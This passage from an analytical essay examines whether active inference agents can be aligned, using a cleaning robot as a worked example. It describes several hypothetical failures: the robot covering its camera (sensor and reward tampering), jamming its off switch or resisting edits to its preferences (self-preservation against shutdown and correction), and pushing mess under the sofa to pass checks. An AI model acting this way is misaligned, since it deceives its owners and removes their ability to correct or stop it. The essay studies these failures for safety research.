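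The experts came from a public collection of agents that other people had already trained by reinforcement learning. Somebody had therefore written a reward function for each problem, and the active inference agent learned its preferences from an agent trained to maximise it. This is a fair way to test the method, but it shows only that a second agent can learn a goal somebody specified for the first, not that anyone can avoid specifying a goal.

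A human expert's recorded behaviour reflects both what the person wanted and what they could manage. A cleaner might need several passes to clean a floor, so that after "mess seen" the next reading is still "mess seen" 60% of the time. A robot that learned its preferences from these pairs of consecutive readings would prefer to see mess again 60% of the time after seeing mess. The robot can usually clean the floor in one pass, but doing so would match this learned preference less closely than doing nothing. After a reading of "mess seen", it would clean with probability 47%, compared with 88% for the original robot.

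The example is harsh, because Shin and colleagues' agents had the same abilities as the experts they learned from. But people usually buy robots to do things that a person can't do, or can't do as fast. A preference learned from an expert's behaviour rewards the robot for reproducing the expert's limits. To correct for this, the designer has to judge which parts of the behaviour the expert wanted and which were only the best the expert could do. An agent that tries to work this out for itself has to infer another person's preferences, which is a different problem.

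### Preferences of more than one person

Even an accurate record of one person's preferences may not be right for a machine. Murray-Smith and colleagues consider a person and a computer as two active inference agents, each with its own preferences, C. They argue that the two sets should align, so that the computer acts in the person's interests, but need not be identical. A tutoring program should sometimes prefer that a pupil struggle now to learn more over the year. A self-driving car should be courteous to other road users even when its passenger is in a hurry, and it also has to keep itself stable, which the passenger may never think about.

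These examples are convincing, and they show that copying the user's preferences into C is not enough. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give the pupil's future, the other drivers and the passenger. Murray-Smith and colleagues list eliciting and validating preferences, and combining those of several people, among the framework's unsolved problems.

Suppose one member of the household would put a probability of 0.9 on "no mess seen" and another only 0.6. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.75. Averaging the rewards they imply gives 0.79. Adding the rewards, as one might if both people's satisfaction counts in full, gives 0.93, which is a stronger preference than either person expressed. Each rule is defensible, but the robot behaves differently under each, and is more willing to leave a doubtful room alone at 0.75 than at 0.93. The household has to choose a rule before anyone can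 set the robot's prior, and it would face the same choice if the robot ran on rewards.

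## Can the agent satisfy its stated preferences in ways nobody wanted?

Even after a household agrees on a number for C, its robot can still satisfy that preference in a way nobody wanted. C puts 0.9 on the reading "no mess seen", but the robot can get that reading without cleaning the room. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, 2025) repeats a standard example from AI safety, a cleaning robot that switches off its camera because it earns reward when its sensors register no mess. This is sensor tampering, in which a machine changes what its sensors report instead of changing the world.

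### Covering the camera

Suppose the cleaning robot has a third action, putting a cap over its camera. The software finds no mess in a black picture, so the reading is always "no mess seen", whether the room is dirty or clean, and the robot's model includes this fact. The predicted probability of "no mess seen" is therefore 1, and the risk is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. The ambiguity is zero because the reading is certain whichever state the room is in.

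| | Clean | Do nothing | Cover the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the room ends up clean | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "no mess seen" | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Risk | 0.008 | 1.590 | 0.105 |
| Ambiguity | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.207 | 1.789 | 0.105 |
| Probability of choice at precision 1 | 43% | 9% | 48% |

The robot now covers its camera more often than it cleans, and a robot that always took the best-scoring action would never clean at all. An auditor who checked only the robot's beliefs would find nothing wrong, because its model correctly records that a covered camera reveals nothing about the room, so it still assigns a 90% probability to the room being dirty.

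On risk alone, cleaning scores better than capping the lens, because a capped lens gives a reading that never varies, which overshoots the preferred 0.9. Adding the ambiguity term reverses that ranking. Designers include the term to draw agents towards reliable senses, but it measures only how predictable the reading is when the state is known, and a capped lens makes the reading perfectly predictable.

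If the cap stays on, covering gains another 0.101 over cleaning at every step, so its advantage grows with the planning horizon. Covering is 1.1 times as probable as cleaning over one step, and over ten steps covering once is 2.75 times as probable as cleaning every time. Strengthening the preference by raising C to 0.99 stopped the robot from cleaning a spotless room, but it also increases the probability of covering from 48% to 60%.

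An ordinary planner with the matching rewards does slightly worse. It earns the full 2.197 points for covering the camera and an expected 1.890 for cleaning, so it covers the camera 53% of the time. The active inference robot's score also includes a loss of 0.206 nats for the information it gives up when it blinds itself. Its curiosity therefore favors cleaning, but too weakly to change the ranking.

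In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) work out when an ordinary reward maximiser has a reason to tamper with its reward. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event then raises the reward it observes. In one example, an agent on a small grid earns reward for the diamonds visible in a goal area. Visiting certain squares tapes a picture of a diamond to the agent's lens. The highest-scoring plan is to fill the whole view with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal.

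Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has some reason not to corrupt its observations if it also uses them to navigate. For the robot, the 0.206 nats measure the strength of that reason. Everitt and colleagues add that the reason disappears when the reward depends on a different observation from the one the agent navigates by. This is the case for the active inference agents that Torresan and colleagues describe, whose preferred observation is the environment's own reward signal. Such an agent could corrupt the reward signal and still find its way.

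### Preferring a clean room to a clean picture

As a remedy, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 rewarding an agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it observes. Active inference already allows a version of this, because a designer can define the preferences over hidden states. Suppose C gives a clean room a probability of 0.9. Covering the camera leaves the room 90% likely to be dirty, so its risk is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), which is 1.978 − 0.220, or 1.758. Cleaning has no risk and an ambiguity of 0.199. At precision 1, the robot now cleans 72% of the time and covers its camera 15% of the time.

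The two ways of writing G can therefore lead to opposite choices. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025), which compares active inference with expected utility theory in economics, describes the versions with preferences on hidden states and on observations as equivalent under some auxiliary assumptions. For the covered camera, they give G values of 1.758 and 0.105 respectively, so a programmer who treated them as interchangeable could turn a robot that leaves the camera alone into one that tampers with it.

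Defining the preference over the state of the room gives the robot a reason to keep the room clean, but doesn't stop it from covering its camera. If the robot plans two steps ahead, its best plan is to clean and then cover the lens. Cleaning scores 0.199, and covering then adds zero, because the room is already as likely to be clean as C requires and a covered lens has no ambiguity. The total is 0.199, compared with 0.397 for cleaning twice. Even a robot that plans only one step ahead would cover its lens after a single reading of "no mess seen", when covering scores 0.184, cleaning 0.199 and doing nothing 0.382.

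The owner gets a room that is probably clean and a robot that won't notice when a child walks in with muddy boots. An ordinary planner rewarded for the state of the room would have no reason to cover the lens, because doing so would be no better than doing nothing. The designer could also drop the ambiguity term and subtract the expected information gain from the risk instead. After the same clean reading, cleaning would then score −0.206 and covering 0.184, because a covered lens yields no information. However, this is no longer the standard expected free energy, and the information-gain term can distract the robot from its task. Doing nothing would score −0.258, better than cleaning, because another look at the room would give the robot more information.

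All these figures depend on the state labelled "room clean" tracking the room. Suppose instead that the robot's model contains nothing about the lens cap, so the robot treats every reading as coming from a camera that is right 95% of the time. Once the cap is on, its belief that the room is dirty falls from 0.9 to 0.32, 0.024 and then 0.001 over three readings. If the robot learned the effects of its actions from these beliefs, it would conclude that covering the lens cleans the room more reliably than cleaning does. With a preference of 0.99 for a clean room, it would then score covering at 0.209 and cleaning at 0.343, and so cover the lens. With a preference of 0.9 it would still clean, but only because covering would make it almost certain of a clean room, which overshoots the target of 0.9.

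Everitt and colleagues state that rewards based on beliefs solve the problem only if the reward function can accurately read from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal this, or its beliefs can't contain the answer. They also warn that a predictive model may change how it encodes its beliefs. One version might encode 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A preference attached to the first position would then favour the opposite state, although nothing in the room had changed. This matters most for learned hidden states, since nobody assigned their meanings.

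### The dark room

The covered camera is a small version of an old objection to the free energy principle. Critics ask why living things, if they minimise surprise, don't find a dark, silent room and stay there. In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), written as a dialogue, Friston replies that surprise exists only relative to a model. A dark room provides very uniform sensations, but an animal whose model predicts a rich and changing world will find the darkness surprising and leave. Animals that evolved in caves do stay in the dark, because their models predict it.

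The reply is correct, but it makes the agent's behavior depend on what the model expects. The robot's C favors "no mess seen", and a capped lens provides that, so this robot prefers the dark. A designer can therefore repair C by adding a third reading, "dark", with a preference of 0.01. Covering the lens would then carry a risk of ln 100, or about 4.6, and the robot would clean instead. The repair would not stop it from taping a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a camera with a picture in front of it is still working correctly, because it shows whatever is there.

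In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone renewed the objection, arguing that Friston's answer risks being either false or empty. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will not linger in them, then one could explain any behaviour by positing a suitable prediction.

There were two replies. In the first, *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues say that an agent minimising free energy over a long period has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it will leave the room and explore. The cleaning robot shows that this is not always enough. Covering its lens loses 0.206 nats of information but lowers the expected surprise of its readings under C by 0.308 nats. The robot would leave the lens uncovered only if it had more to learn from the room or had weaker preferences about its readings.

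*Controlled Optimism*, by Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, relies on "optimistic predictions" that drive an animal to make them come true. For example, the animal's body expects adequate glucose even during a famine. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, imagines a "Homeostatic Room" with a thermostat and a drip that supplies everything the body needs. Few people would stay there. The rejoinder objects that calling a prediction optimistic presupposes that the agent desires the outcome, although the theory was supposed to do without desires.

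This complaint is serious for a theory of the mind but less so for a machine, because a designer puts desires into C on purpose and doesn't need to derive them from a principle. The reply from Van de Cruys and colleagues has a more practical consequence for engineers. They treat goals and beliefs as differing by degree, depending on how confidently the agent expects to reach the outcome. In their example, a child who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics finds out that she isn't and revises the expectation, so the goal becomes a belief. A cleaning robot built this way might, after enough failures, stop trying to get the room clean and start expecting it to be dirty. Keeping C fixed prevents this, but it also means the robot never gives up.

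In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) simulated agents in a world with two rooms. One was an empty "dark room", and the other contained two moving particles that the agent could freeze when they came into view. The agents received no external reward and differed in what they minimised or sought.

| What the agent pursues | What it did |
|---|---|
| Low surprise about its observations | Often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving |
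| Information about hidden states | Found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them |
| Beliefs that stay concentrated on the same few hidden states throughout | Sought out the particles and froze them |

The first row shows the dark-room objection in an implemented agent. Moving the objective from observations to beliefs about hidden states stopped the hiding, just as it stopped the cleaning robot from neglecting a dirty room. Rhinehart and colleagues stress that the third agent works only if its model represents the particles even when they are out of view, which is the tracking condition again. But unlike the other two, the third agent also has a drive to keep the world from changing. Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that finds a goat that has wandered out of sight, then builds a fence around it. They regard this drive for control as a strength, because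 they want agents that learn skills without instruction. In a household, the same drive could lead an agent to restrict people, since they also move unpredictably.

### Staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different goals to favour the same means, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. An agent that aims to clean a room and one that aims to make a fortune are both more likely to succeed if nobody switches them off.

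One argument holds that minimising expected free energy is the same thing as instrumental convergence. The theory sets no limit on how far ahead an agent should plan. A machine might operate indefinitely, and its total expected free energy over an indefinite future is infinite. The agent can still make progress by getting better at planning further ahead and carrying out its plans, which would help it pursue any goal. On this argument, any sufficiently capable agent of this kind will seek to preserve and improve itself, whatever preferences its C contains.

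The robot example shows how much of this is right. Suppose that dirt returns every night, so each morning the room is 90% likely to be dirty, and that C assigns a probability of 0.9 to the room being clean at the end of each day. The risk is zero on a day when the robot cleans and 1.758 on a day when it doesn't. The owner intends to switch the robot off for good at the end of the first day. The robot can spend that day cleaning, or it can spend it jamming the switch and then clean every day afterwards.

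| Days the robot plans ahead | Total risk if it cleans and the owner switches it off | Total risk if it jams the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.758 |
| 2 | 1.758 | 1.758 |
| 3 | 3.516 | 1.758 |
| 10 | 15.820 | 1.758 |

With a horizon of three days or more, the robot does better by jamming the switch. C contains nothing about survival, and the robot resists only because a switched-off robot can't clean. This supports the core of the argument, but resistance doesn't follow from free energy minimisation alone. The same robot planning one day ahead leaves the switch alone. Resistance also requires a model that includes the switch and an action that jams it, and an ordinary planner with the same model and horizon would resist too. Similarly, the agent will work on its own planning ability only if its model represents that ability as something its actions can change.

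A capable agent might come to believe that it is a free energy minimiser, perhaps by reading the literature, but this is a weak reason to expect it to value being one above the goals its designers gave it. Under the free energy principle, an oil drop is a free energy minimiser too. The belief would affect the agent's choices only if its preferences, C, covered what kind of thing the agent is, and a designer who wrote C by hand would have to include that.

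### Editing the robot's preferences

Proponents of active inference emphasise a finer form of control than an off switch: the owner can open the model and change the agent's preferences, C. A planner may have a reason to prevent this too, because it has to judge the edit by the preferences it holds now.

Suppose the owner plans to rewrite C at the end of the first day so that the robot leaves the room alone. Measured against the robot's present C, every later day then has a risk of 1.758, just as if the owner had switched the robot off. The totals are the same as in the table, so a robot that takes the edit into account and plans three or more days ahead will try to stop the edit.

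Everitt and colleagues show that the robot need not take the edit into account. They compare agents in a version of their grid where the reward function initially rewards rocks, although the user wants diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the function changes to reward diamonds. The agent can also reach squares that alter the reward function directly. An ordinary reward maximiser uses them to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A second agent judges the future by its current reward function and foresees that a new one would change its behaviour, so it avoids the user and collects rocks. A third also judges by its current reward function, but plans as if that function would govern all its later actions. It therefore expects no benefit from avoiding the user, so it walks past, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

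They prove that the last kind of agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function if two conditions hold. The function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, and it must score states of the world, not the reward settings themselves. Privacy can fail in practice. For example, an agent might want to change its goals to convince others that it will cooperate.

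Standard active inference seems safe in this respect, though by accident. As Wei explained, the usual scheme scores fixed lists of actions. In the list "clean, clean, clean", the robot cleans on all three days even if the owner edits C in the meantime, so the edit doesn't affect the forecast and the robot has no reason to prevent it. More advanced schemes, in which the agent anticipates its own later choices, could be safe or unsafe, depending on whether the designer has it predict those choices from its present C or from the edited one.

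The protection does not cover the off switch, which belongs in B because it changes what the action "clean" does to the room. The protection would also fail if the robot learned from experience that its cleaning stops working after the owner has opened the lid. Everitt and colleagues point out another drawback, which is that an agent that doesn't defend its goals against its owner also leaves them open to accidental changes. A burglar could also rewrite C as easily as the owner could.

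The robot could also edit C. If it scored each future by the C it would have at that time, it could set the preference for "no mess seen" to 0.14, leave the dirty room alone and score 0.199, slightly better than the 0.207 for cleaning. Scoring every future by the present C removes this incentive. Kiefer makes the same point about digital agents in general, which have no motive to rewrite their goals because they would use their current goals to decide whether to do so.

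### Bounded targets, caution and blind spots

Defenders of active inference can reply that its goals are homeostatic, meaning they have a target value, as body temperature does. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine makes as many paperclips as possible and wrecks the world in the process. Kiefer suggests in a note that a "paperclip stabilizer" might be less threatening than a maximiser.

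The covered camera offers some support for this. With a softer C, a permanent reading of "no mess seen" exceeds the preferred probability by more, so it carries a larger penalty. Cleaning scores better than covering the lens if the preference for "no mess seen" is below about 0.81. At 0.8, cleaning scores 0.211 and covering scores 0.223, where lower is better. An ordinary reward maximiser has no such threshold because it always prefers a certain good reading to a likely one.

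A bounded target also avoids some faults of rewarding an activity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a laundry agent that earns reward for cleaning clothes, so it dirties clean ones to wash them again. The cleaning robot gains nothing from the act of cleaning because its C concerns only the result. But the target can cause a milder version of the same fault. A robot that aims for a clean room only 90% of the time can prefer to clean a spotless room and risk dirtying it.

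The table of days shows the limit of this reply. The robot that jammed its switch had a bounded, homeostatic target and reached it exactly on every day it cleaned. Unlike a thermostat, which also has a modest aim, the robot could plan three days ahead. A bounded goal limits how far the agent changes the room, but not how much effort it will spend keeping the room at its target or whom it will obstruct.

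The second reply is that the scoring makes agents cautious. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues describe expected free energy as a conservative bound on expected utility plus expected information gain, and use this to sketch agents that act cautiously. Kuhn disputes that this caution is unique to active inference. Economists have long modelled caution with a concave utility function, in which each further gain is worth less than the last. Kuhn also gives a case where active inference isn't cautious. A paraglider can try for a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60% chance of success or a 1.5-kilometre one with a 40% chance, and failure means falling into a chasm. The active inference agent is indifferent, because both options have an expected height of 0.6 kilometres and equally uncertain outcomes. An agent whose utility is the square root of the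 height scores them at 0.60 and 0.49 and picks the safer mountain.

In the off-switch case, the robot is cautious only about outcomes that C covers. If a dirty room is the only thing that can go wrong, jamming the switch is the cautious option. The designer can change this by adding an outcome to C, "the owner can't switch the robot off", and giving it a probability of one in a thousand. Jamming then incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats a day, far more than the 1.758 it avoids, and the robot leaves the switch alone however far ahead it plans. This reduces the danger more than the other available replies do, and anyone can check that C contains the entry. But the entry covers only the switch. The designer would have to think of and add further entries to stop the robot from hiding under the sofa or persuading the owner's children to keep the owner away.

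One could also reply that an agent can't plan against someone who is missing from its model. The original cleaning robot has no state for a switch, an owner or an edit, so it can't resist any of them, however well it plans. For a small, hand-written agent, this is a real assurance that an auditor can confirm by reading the list of states. But, as with the missing vase, the robot can't take care of an owner who isn't in its model. A robot that shares a house with people will work better if its model includes them, so the designer has a reason to give up this protection as the robot becomes more useful. An agent that adds states to its own model might add its owner and a switch to that model without anyone deciding that it should.

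### Machines without motives of their own

Kiefer, who lists VERSES among the affiliations on the paper, thinks homeostatic goals don't address the real problem, which is running agents on digital computers at all. In Kiefer's account, living things produce entropy (disorder), and their structure, such as a body plan or a nervous system, constrains how they do it. Kiefer considers beliefs comparatively easy to build, because almost any lasting trace can store information. A desire, by contrast, has to originate movement from within, and in an organism that movement comes from the same constant physical activity that keeps it alive.

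A digital computer suppresses such processes. Its circuits filter out small fluctuations so that every transistor is either on or off, and a simulated agent would break down if they got through. Kiefer compares this to a sign made of flaming letters. The message depends on the shape someone gave the letters, and any other source of light would do as well as fire. In a brain, by contrast, the fluctuations are part of the computation. Kiefer follows other researchers in calling this "mortal computation", because the software cannot outlast its hardware.

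On this view, a simulated agent only carries out its encoded objective, so it has no reason to reject an easy way to score well. People can stimulate their pleasure centres with drugs, but they can also see this as a problem and change their habits. Kiefer argues that a pure reinforcement learning agent cannot judge its behaviour this way, so we should expect it to hack its reward if it is capable enough. Minimising free energy in software doesn't help, because the program is still a fixed law of the agent's world. Kiefer notes that a powerful text predictor might seize resources to ensure that it received only predictable inputs, and adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'."

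If Kiefer is right, active inference agents on ordinary computers can't be aligned by design, because no entry in C is a value the machine holds. "Deep alignment" would require hardware in which the reasoning is carried out by its own randomness, so that the agent at least valued something. Kiefer admits that valuing something is a long way from valuing what people value. On this account, plankton are deeply aligned with humans, and agreement on particular goals depends on a shared scale of life, culture and history. Kiefer also urges great caution about creating complex synthetic life of this kind.

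The paper offers no experiment, and the cleaning robot gives a simpler explanation of reward hacking. The robot covered its lens because its preferences, C, were about the camera's reading, and a capped lens gives an unambiguous one. The arithmetic would be the same on any hardware, living or digital. Changing what C applies to kept the robot working on the dirty room, and changing the ambiguity term removed its remaining reason to cover the lens, all without giving the robot motives of its own.

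Such motives don't prevent the problem either. Everitt and colleagues describe experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button for stimulation until they forgot to eat and sleep. Kiefer treats such behaviour as pathological in living things and normal in simulated ones. That may be a fair description, but it means we can't tell the two apart by reward hacking alone.

Kiefer's argument is partly reassuring, since it counts against simulated agents spontaneously becoming successful schemers. The jammed switch weakens this reassurance, because the robot would have obstructed its owner whether or not it cared about anything. It needed only a model that included the switch, three days of foresight and a preference for clean rooms. Kiefer's warning about misplaced trust holds up better. Kiefer sees the most serious immediate danger as people trusting systems that only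 appear to be coherent agents, because their good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

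## Does the agent stay readable when its model is learned at scale?

So far a designer has typed in every number in the cleaning robot's model. That soon becomes impossible as the model grows. If the robot looks after ten rooms, each dirty or clean, the house has 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, and a full transition table for one action has about a million entries. The designer can shrink this to ten tables of four entries by assuming that the rooms don't affect one another, but then the model can't represent mud spreading from the hall to the kitchen. The number of possible observations can grow even faster. A black-and-white picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take 2^1,024 forms, and nobody can write down a probability for each.

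*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from VERSES researchers about an agent that learns simple video games, acknowledges that people usually build active inference models by hand for a single task, using knowledge specific to it. The alternative is structure learning, in which the agent chooses the model's variables and connections itself.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish mechanistic transparency, where every variable has a defined role in the calculation, from semantic transparency, where a person can interpret the agent's states and preferences as beliefs and desires. Learning preserves mechanistic transparency, because an entry in B is still a transition probability whether a designer set it or the agent learned it. But learning may not preserve semantic transparency. The cleaning robot's states had meanings because a designer called them "dirty" and "clean" and chose the other numbers to match,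 and no one does this for learned states.

### The number of possible structures

Researchers usually draw the structure of a model as a directed graph, with a node for each variable, an arrow from each cause to its effect, and no loops. The number of such graphs on n variables, a(n), follows a recurrence:

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k+1) × binom(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k), for k from 1 to n, with a(0) = 1

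Each term multiplies the number of ways to choose k variables that have no causes, the number of ways those variables can point or not point at the others, and the number of graphs on the others. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

| Variables | Possible graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
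| 10 | about 4.2 × 10^18 |

A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would need about 132 years to score all the graphs in the last row. That count includes only the possible arrangements of arrows between variables that someone has already chosen. A structure learning agent also has to decide how many hidden variables there are and how many values each can take. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa and colleagues call this growth in the number of possible structures one of the main intrinsic difficulties of structure learning.

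No agent searches the whole space of model structures. Some methods keep a few candidates and alter them a little at a time, while others train a neural network to propose structures. Da Costa and colleagues recommend that an agent hold beliefs about several structures at once, because committing to one risks overfitting. This is statistically sound, but it gives an auditor more to read. If an agent puts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three maps of the house, the auditor has to inspect all three, because each decision may depend on all of them.

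### Why data cannot name a state

More data doesn't always settle which structure is right. Suppose a long record lists both the true condition of the room and the camera reading. In the robot's model, dirt causes the reading, so the probability of "dirty" together with "mess seen" is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. In a reversed model, the reading causes the dirt. "Mess seen" then has probability 0.86, the probability of "dirty" given that reading is 0.994, and the product is again 0.855. The two models agree on all four combinations of room condition and reading, so observation alone can't distinguish them. An agent that can act is better placed to do so, because covering the lens changes the reading but not the dirt.

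The record normally doesn't include the room's true condition. Suppose the robot takes one reading each morning and sees mess on 86% of mornings. Its original model, in which the room is dirty 90% of the time and the camera errs one time in twenty, fits this perfectly. So does a model in which the room is dirty 86% of the time and the camera never errs. After a reading of "no mess seen", the original model gives a 0.32 chance of dirt and the other gives zero. Taking two readings each morning would separate them, because the original model predicts that the readings will disagree 9.5% of the time and the other predicts that they never will, but the designer has to know to run this test.

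Fitting a model doesn't label its hidden states, even when the fit is perfect. Swapping the numbers of two hidden states, along with the matching rows and columns of every table, leaves the model's evidence unchanged. A model with 20 hidden states, like the one Wei and colleagues fitted to highway drivers, has about 2.4 × 10^18 such renumberings. Da Costa and colleagues want learning methods to treat all of these as one model, which would make the search much smaller. Someone would still have to look at each state and decide what to call it.

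A more serious difficulty is that model evidence can be higher for a model that merges states people want to keep apart. Evidence increases with accuracy and decreases with complexity, and neither depends on what the owner cares about. Suppose that on 20 mornings the robot's camera detects no dirt, apart from one false alarm. The room was clean on ten of those mornings, and on the other ten there was dirt under the sofa, where the camera can't see it. One model has a single state for all 20 mornings. The other has separate states for "clean" and "dirt under the sofa", and we give it the advantage of knowing which mornings were which. Both models start out treating every possible error rate for the camera as equally likely.

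The single-state model gives the 20 readings a probability of 1/420. The two-state model gives them 1/1,210 because it has to learn the error rate twice. The evidence therefore favours merging the states by about 2.9 to 1. An agent that learns to gather evidence for its own model has a reason to drop the distinction, and it would be right to do so if predicting the camera were all that mattered.

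### A state called "clean"

Suppose the robot has learned its model this way, with one state that usually comes with "mess seen" and another that usually comes with "no mess seen". An engineer looks at the readings and names the states "dirty" and "clean", but the "clean" state actually tracks whether no mess is visible. The designer follows the advice from the camera-covering example and defines the preference over hidden states, with 0.9 on "clean". The robot can also push mess under the sofa, which leaves none visible 90% of the time, as often as cleaning does.

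| | Clean | Push the mess under the sofa | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the state named "clean" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability that the room is really clean | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.199 | 0.199 | 1.956 |
| Probability of choice at precision 1 | 46% | 46% | 8% |

The robot is indifferent between cleaning and hiding the mess. If pushing worked 98% of the time and the designer raised the preference to 0.99, the robot would hide the mess 53% of the time and clean 46%.

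The stored numbers would pass every check that an auditor could run on them. The preference is for a clean room, the transition table correctly predicts what the camera will show after each action, and the choice follows from the scores. Comparing the model with more camera readings would only confirm it. Somebody can find the fault by looking under the sofa, which means checking the state against information that the robot never had. This takes little work for a model with two states, but for one with thousands, somebody has to identify the states that matter to the agent's goals and check each of them.

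### Expressive, searchable and interpretable models

Da Costa and colleagues list what a space of candidate models would need for agents to learn from it at scale. The space has to be expressive enough to approximate any natural interaction between an agent and its surroundings and coarse enough to search feasibly, and they acknowledge that these two requirements are in tension. Each model should also be interpretable and allow fast perception, learning and action.

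Their examples also suggest that more expressive models are harder to interpret. Da Costa and colleagues concede that probabilistic programs, which are code that includes random choices, can describe almost anything but are not always easy to interpret. They add in a footnote that using neural networks to represent irregular motion "would likely hinder interpretability".

Da Costa and colleagues prefer models that break complicated motion into simple pieces. A ball on a pool table follows one rule while it rolls across the open cloth and another when it hits a cushion, and a hidden switch indicates which rule applies. A person can easily name those pieces. Motion that is curved everywhere is harder to describe this way. Making a straight-line approximation of a smooth curve a hundred times more accurate takes about ten times as many pieces. If the motion depends on four quantities, such as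 position and velocity in two directions, it can take up to 10^4 times as many. Each piece is still a simple rule, but few people would want to name that many. Da Costa and colleagues say only that models in their preferred class "may be interpretable", and they expect the class to be too limited for many purposes.

They also suggest building "core knowledge" into the agent, meaning the assumptions about objects, places, numbers and other minds that human infants seem to start with. This narrows the search a great deal. It also makes the agent easier to read, because an auditor doesn't have to decipher a category for objects if the agent starts with one that is already labeled. But the assumptions have to be true. One of their examples is that agents can interact at a distance and objects can't, so if the system sees two things interact at a distance, it can be certain that at least one of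 them is an agent. A wireless doorbell breaks this rule, since the button and the chime interact at a distance and neither is an agent.

### Neural networks inside the agent

Deep active inference, one of several approaches to larger models, keeps the free energy objective and uses neural networks for some or all of the tables. One network typically turns a picture into a belief about hidden states, another predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and a third predicts the picture that a state would produce. The agent learns all their weights. These networks are large even for simple tasks. One with a 64-by-64 greyscale input and a single layer of 256 units has more than a million weights.

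An auditor can still point to the belief, the forecast and the score of each policy, because the program computes them separately. But the hidden state is a list of unlabeled numbers. *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (Fountas, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) reports that the agent's hidden states became "disentangled" in a toy world of moving shapes, meaning that separate numbers tracked separate properties of the scene. A researcher can work out what one of these numbers represents by changing it and seeing how the predicted picture changes. This helps, but it is the same kind of work people do to interpret other neural networks.

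Sometimes the preferences are also in a network, as with Shin and colleagues' agent, which learned them from expert players. To find out what these preferences are, an auditor has to give the agent situations and record its responses, and may still miss a situation that matters. The claim that a user can open the model and read its goals doesn't hold for this kind of agent.

Da Costa and colleagues would also allow neural networks to quickly approximate the results of exact inference. This harms readability less, because the hidden states keep whatever names they had. An auditor can check the approximation against exact inference in a small model, but in a large one the exact calculation is too slow, so the approximation is hard to check.

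### Learning without neural networks

In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) scaled up the discrete tables instead. Their method divides a picture into small blocks, summarises each block by a few numbers, and rounds those numbers to a handful of levels. It then groups neighbouring blocks and gives each distinct combination in the training pictures its own state. It repeats this grouping until one state describes the whole picture. For video, it also groups over time, so a state near the top stands for a short sequence of events.

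The method gives each state only one parent at the level above, so a person can trace any patch of the picture up through the levels without having to separate competing causes. *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (2026), a guide to inspecting or rebuilding these models, calls discrete active inference models "especially transparent" because they express their likelihoods, transitions and preferences as simple probability tables. This is what Wilson and colleagues call mechanistic transparency.

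It is harder to say what the states mean. Friston and colleagues built a model of handwritten digits from 13 examples of each digit. It has more than 6,000 states at the lowest level and 130 at the third, one for each training image. A person could describe one of those 130 as "the fourth example of a seven", but that description gives little information about sevens in general. The ten states at the top have ordinary names, from zero to nine, but the researchers supplied them as labels. When they switched individual lower states on and off, each one changed a small patch of the picture. They could show each change as an image, but most of these images don't correspond to any word.

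The same experiment is some of the best evidence that these agents represent their own uncertainty. After learning from 10,000 images, the model classified 95.1% of unseen digits correctly. It was right 99.8% of the time on the half of the images to which it assigned the highest probability, which implies about 90.4% on the other half. A user could use this probability to decide which answers to check by hand. Friston and colleagues chose not to benchmark their models, so the result doesn't show that this probability is a better guide than the confidence scores of an ordinary neural network.

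Their model of the video game Pong shows another way in which learning can hide a goal. The program moved the paddle at random for 21,280 frames, and the researchers kept 1,024 of them, made up of stretches that began and ended with a hit and contained no misses. From these the method built 233 events, each four time steps long. The agent never missed the ball in their demonstration. It plans by looking for a path to an event that contains a hit, so an auditor can see that it favours hits. But nothing in the model represents missing the ball, because the researchers had thrown those frames away. An auditor who reads only the model will not find the data selection rule that makes the agent avoid misses.

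If a designer trained the cleaning robot only on recordings in which the vase survived, the robot might well imitate the careful behaviour in them, but it would have no state for a broken vase, no entry in C against one and no way to tell that a new situation put the vase at risk. Friston and colleagues call their models "necessarily brittle" because they don't recognise events they haven't encountered before. In a harder game based on Breakout, the agent sometimes missed the ball and then had to wait for a situation it recognised before it could play well again.

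The explanation for why this agent moved its paddle left is also odd. The cleaning robot scored each of its actions, but the Pong agent has no representation of moving the paddle. Its top level predicts the next event, its lower levels turn this into a prediction of the screen, and a separate step picks the movement that best makes the row of the picture showing the paddle match that prediction. A faithful explanation would be that the agent expected the paddle to be further left. Active inference is supposed to work this way, but a user would probably find "to reach the ball" more helpful.

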